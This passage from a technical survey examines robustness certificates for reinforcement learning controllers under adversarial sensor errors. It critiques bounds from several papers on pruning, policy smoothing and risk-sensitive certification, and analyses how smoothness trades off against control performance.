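TV_max is the largest total variation distance between the policy's action probabilities at a true state and at any allowed false reading of it. R_max is the largest absolute reward in one step. With γ = 0.99, α is about 19,800 times R_max. Since no policy can lose more than 200 times R_max, the bound is informative only if TV_max is below about 0.01. For a policy that picks the highest-scoring action, the distance is either 0 or 1, so the bound is useless if an allowed error can change the action in even one state. The 2023 bound with a multiplier of about 14,000 is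 the same result rewritten for the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

A more recent certificate replaces the total variation distance with a Lipschitz bound. Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, studied policies whose engineers prune them, which means setting some of the network's weights to zero. For an error of length ε, they prove

V − Ṽ ≤ α c L̃ ε

Here L̃ is a Lipschitz bound equal to the product of the norms of each layer's weights, and c depends on how random the actions are. The proof assumes that the policy draws its action from either a normal distribution with fixed variance or a categorical distribution computed from scores. Pruning can only shrink L̃ and so tighten the certificate, but further training may enlarge L̃ again.

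Pedley and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be loose, and their own settings show by how much. With γ = 0.99 and a standard deviation of 0.1 in the actions, c is about 4 and αc is about 79,000 times R_max. The certificate then gives information only if L̃ε is below 0.0025. Their experiment on the simulated hopper allows an error of 0.075 in each of eleven readings, or a length of up to 0.25, so L̃ would have to be below 0.01. A hopper with so flat a policy would barely react to its own fall. (For score-based policies, the paper sets c to 1/4, which appears to be too small. With two actions it should be √2/4, or about 0.35.)

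L̃ can fall while the policy itself becomes more sensitive. Suppose a network calculates the same signal twice and subtracts one copy from the other, so its output never changes with the reading. Pruning one of the two final weights lowers L̃ from 2 to 1.4 but raises the true slope from 0 to 1. The paper's title therefore holds for the certificate but not for every policy.

In the experiments, removing the smallest weights often helped. At the best pruning level for each of three simulated robots, average reward under attack was 23–26% higher than without pruning. The gain was not reliable, though. In the worst of five training runs, the pruned walker's reward under attack was about half that of the unpruned baseline.

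### Guarantees for a whole run

A guarantee for each step fails as soon as one step isn't covered. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by certifying the total reward of a run. Their controller adds fresh noise to the readings at every step and acts on the result, without averaging over copies. If a run reaches a chosen reward with probability p when nobody interferes, then under attack it still does so with probability at least

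Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σₛ)

where B is the ℓ2 length of all the errors in the run taken together. The attacker may watch the run and save the errors for the most important moments. Kumar and colleagues prove that even this attacker can do no better than the bound for one who spends the whole budget on a single reading at the first step. In Pong and in balancing a pole on a cart, the rewards they could guarantee were higher than those that unprotected policies actually earned under attack.

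The guarantee is harder to keep over longer runs because B grows with time. As *CROP* (2021) shows in a related certificate, errors of length ε at each of H steps have a combined length of up to ε√H. In the 100-sensor example, an error of 1σ at each step has almost no effect on the chi-squared alarm, but the combined length is 10σ over 100 steps and 30σ over 900. Keeping the guarantee at one half with p = 0.99997 would take smoothing noise of 2.5σ for 100 steps and 7.5σ for 900.

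*Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) certifies the average total reward instead of the chance of reaching a target. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, extend this to operators who dislike bad outcomes more than they like good ones. Their measure is

(1/β) ln E[exp(β × total reward)], with β < 0

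which is roughly the average reward minus a penalty for its variance. A more negative β gives a larger penalty. Their program replaces the set of possible attacks with a larger set that is easier to search, finds the worst case in that set and estimates it from simulated runs. The result holds with 99% confidence.

The certificate assumes that the attacker changes only the first observation. The proof by Kumar and colleagues justifies this assumption for an ℓ2 budget. The paper also states its method for budgets in other norms, where the assumption is less safe. For instance, with 100 sensors and 100 steps, errors with an ℓ4 norm of ε have an ℓ2 norm of 10ε if they are spread evenly across all sensors and steps, so an attack on the first step alone may not be the worst.

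The larger set also makes the certificate loose. In the Lunar Lander game, the smoothing noise was 0.05 and the budgets ran up to 1, or 20 times the noise. At a budget of 0.2, the total variation distance between normal and attacked first readings is already 95%. The version of the certificate based on that distance must then allow for 95% of the probability shifting to the worst outcomes, so it can guarantee little more than the worst possible result.

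The experiments also suggest a way to improve a guarantee without smoothing the policy. Li and colleagues trained a controller to decide when to repair a machine that wears out. Repair costs 2 before a breakdown and 5 after one. Training with moderate risk aversion left the policy's boundary sharp but moved it so that the controller repaired earlier. This raised the certified result, because a reading that was somewhat too low was less likely to delay a necessary repair. With stronger risk aversion (β = −0.8), the controller repaired too early and the certified result fell.

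### What smoothness costs

There is a theorem that says a smooth policy need not sacrifice much performance. Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, consider a plant with n possible actions, rewards between −1 and 1, and action values with a Lipschitz bound K. For any ρ above zero, they prove that some policy loses at most 2ρ/(1 − γ) compared with the best one and satisfies

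‖π(·|s) − π(·|s′)‖₁ ≤ n ln(n) K ‖s − s′‖ / ρ

The left side adds up the changes in the action probabilities between states s and s′. The policy in the proof gives higher-valued actions higher probabilities instead of always taking the best one. It randomizes most where the values are nearly equal and a wrong choice therefore loses little value.

They also prove that if the right side of that inequality is L‖s − s′‖, errors of length e reduce the return by at most 2Le/(1 − γ)². Adding the two losses and choosing the best ρ gives a joint guarantee for the check and the policy:

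total loss ≤ 4 √(n ln(n) K e) / (1 − γ)^1.5

This bound is proportional to the square root of e, so a check that halves the largest undetected error lowers it by 29%. With two actions and γ = 0.99, the bound is below the largest possible loss of 200 only if Ke is less than 0.0018, which means that an undetected error changes the value of an action by no more than about 0.2% of the largest one-step reward.

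The theorem's assumptions are also stricter than they look. Bukharin and colleagues derive K from how fast the probabilities of the next state change with the current state, and they list pendulums as smooth plants. But in a pendulum without randomness, two different angles lead with certainty to two different next states. The probabilities therefore don't overlap, however close the angles are, and their formula gives no finite K. The proof needs only a finite K, which Rachelson and Lagoudakis's formula can establish when small differences in the plant's state grow slowly enough.

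The sharp swing-up policy of Barbara and colleagues therefore doesn't contradict the theorem. Their smooth policy outputs a single torque, which must pass through zero to get from −1 to 1, and torque near zero does little to swing the pendulum up. A randomized policy can change its probabilities gradually and still apply full torque every time. In practice, random choices made 20 times a second would partly cancel out, so randomization wouldn't remove all of the performance loss caused by smoothness.

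In studies that measured the effect, limiting how much a policy's action can change often reduced performance only slightly or even improved it. Zhang and colleagues penalized policies for changing their action in response to small changes in the state, and tested them on three simulated robots against five attacks.

| Robot | Budget per reading | Ordinary policy, no error | Ordinary, random error | Ordinary, worst attack | Smoothed, no error | Smoothed, worst attack |
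|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,168 | 2,915 | 734 | 3,523 | 1,403 |
| Walker | 0.05 | 4,620 | 4,480 | 914 | 4,912 | 2,468 |
| Humanoid | 0.075 | 5,271 | 5,648 | 884 | 6,624 | 6,074 |

The smoothed policies earned more reward even without sensor errors, most clearly for the humanoid, which has 376 readings. Moderate smoothing also helped in later experiments with real robots. However, the penalty doesn't fix a value of L, so these policies may still be steep in places that training never reached. The pendulum, with its minimum L between 3 and 4, is still the clearer example of a task that limits how smooth a policy can be.

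### Small errors that add up

The joint condition limits the change in the action at one step. Whether the plant stays near its intended path depends on what the control loop does with that change afterwards. Suppose one unit of action moves the plant by G, and the loop multiplies any existing deviation by q at each step. If q is below 1, repeated errors can push the plant away by at most

G L e / (1 − q)

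This is ten times the effect of a single step when q = 0.9 and a hundred times when q = 0.99. If q is 1 or more, there is no limit.

Smoothing the policy can raise q. In the earlier example, where a deviation grows by 20% per step without control, a policy with slope k gives q = 1.2 − k. Lowering k reduces the change in action at one step but increases the lasting deviation, so an engineer who looked only at L·e would choose the worse controller.

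The error e can also grow if each prediction starts from the last reading, as in the tank example. In the pendulum illustration with a 3σ alarm, the angle reading can then drift by 0.026 radians at every step. After 20 steps, or one second, it can be wrong by 0.52 radians. With L = 4, that is enough to reverse the torque completely, although no single step exceeded the limit of 0.10. Even a perfect cumulative test would not stop the drift if the attack is hidden from every detector. The joint condition then applies to a whole run only if another measurement, which the attacker can't alter, keeps the predictions close to the plant's true state.
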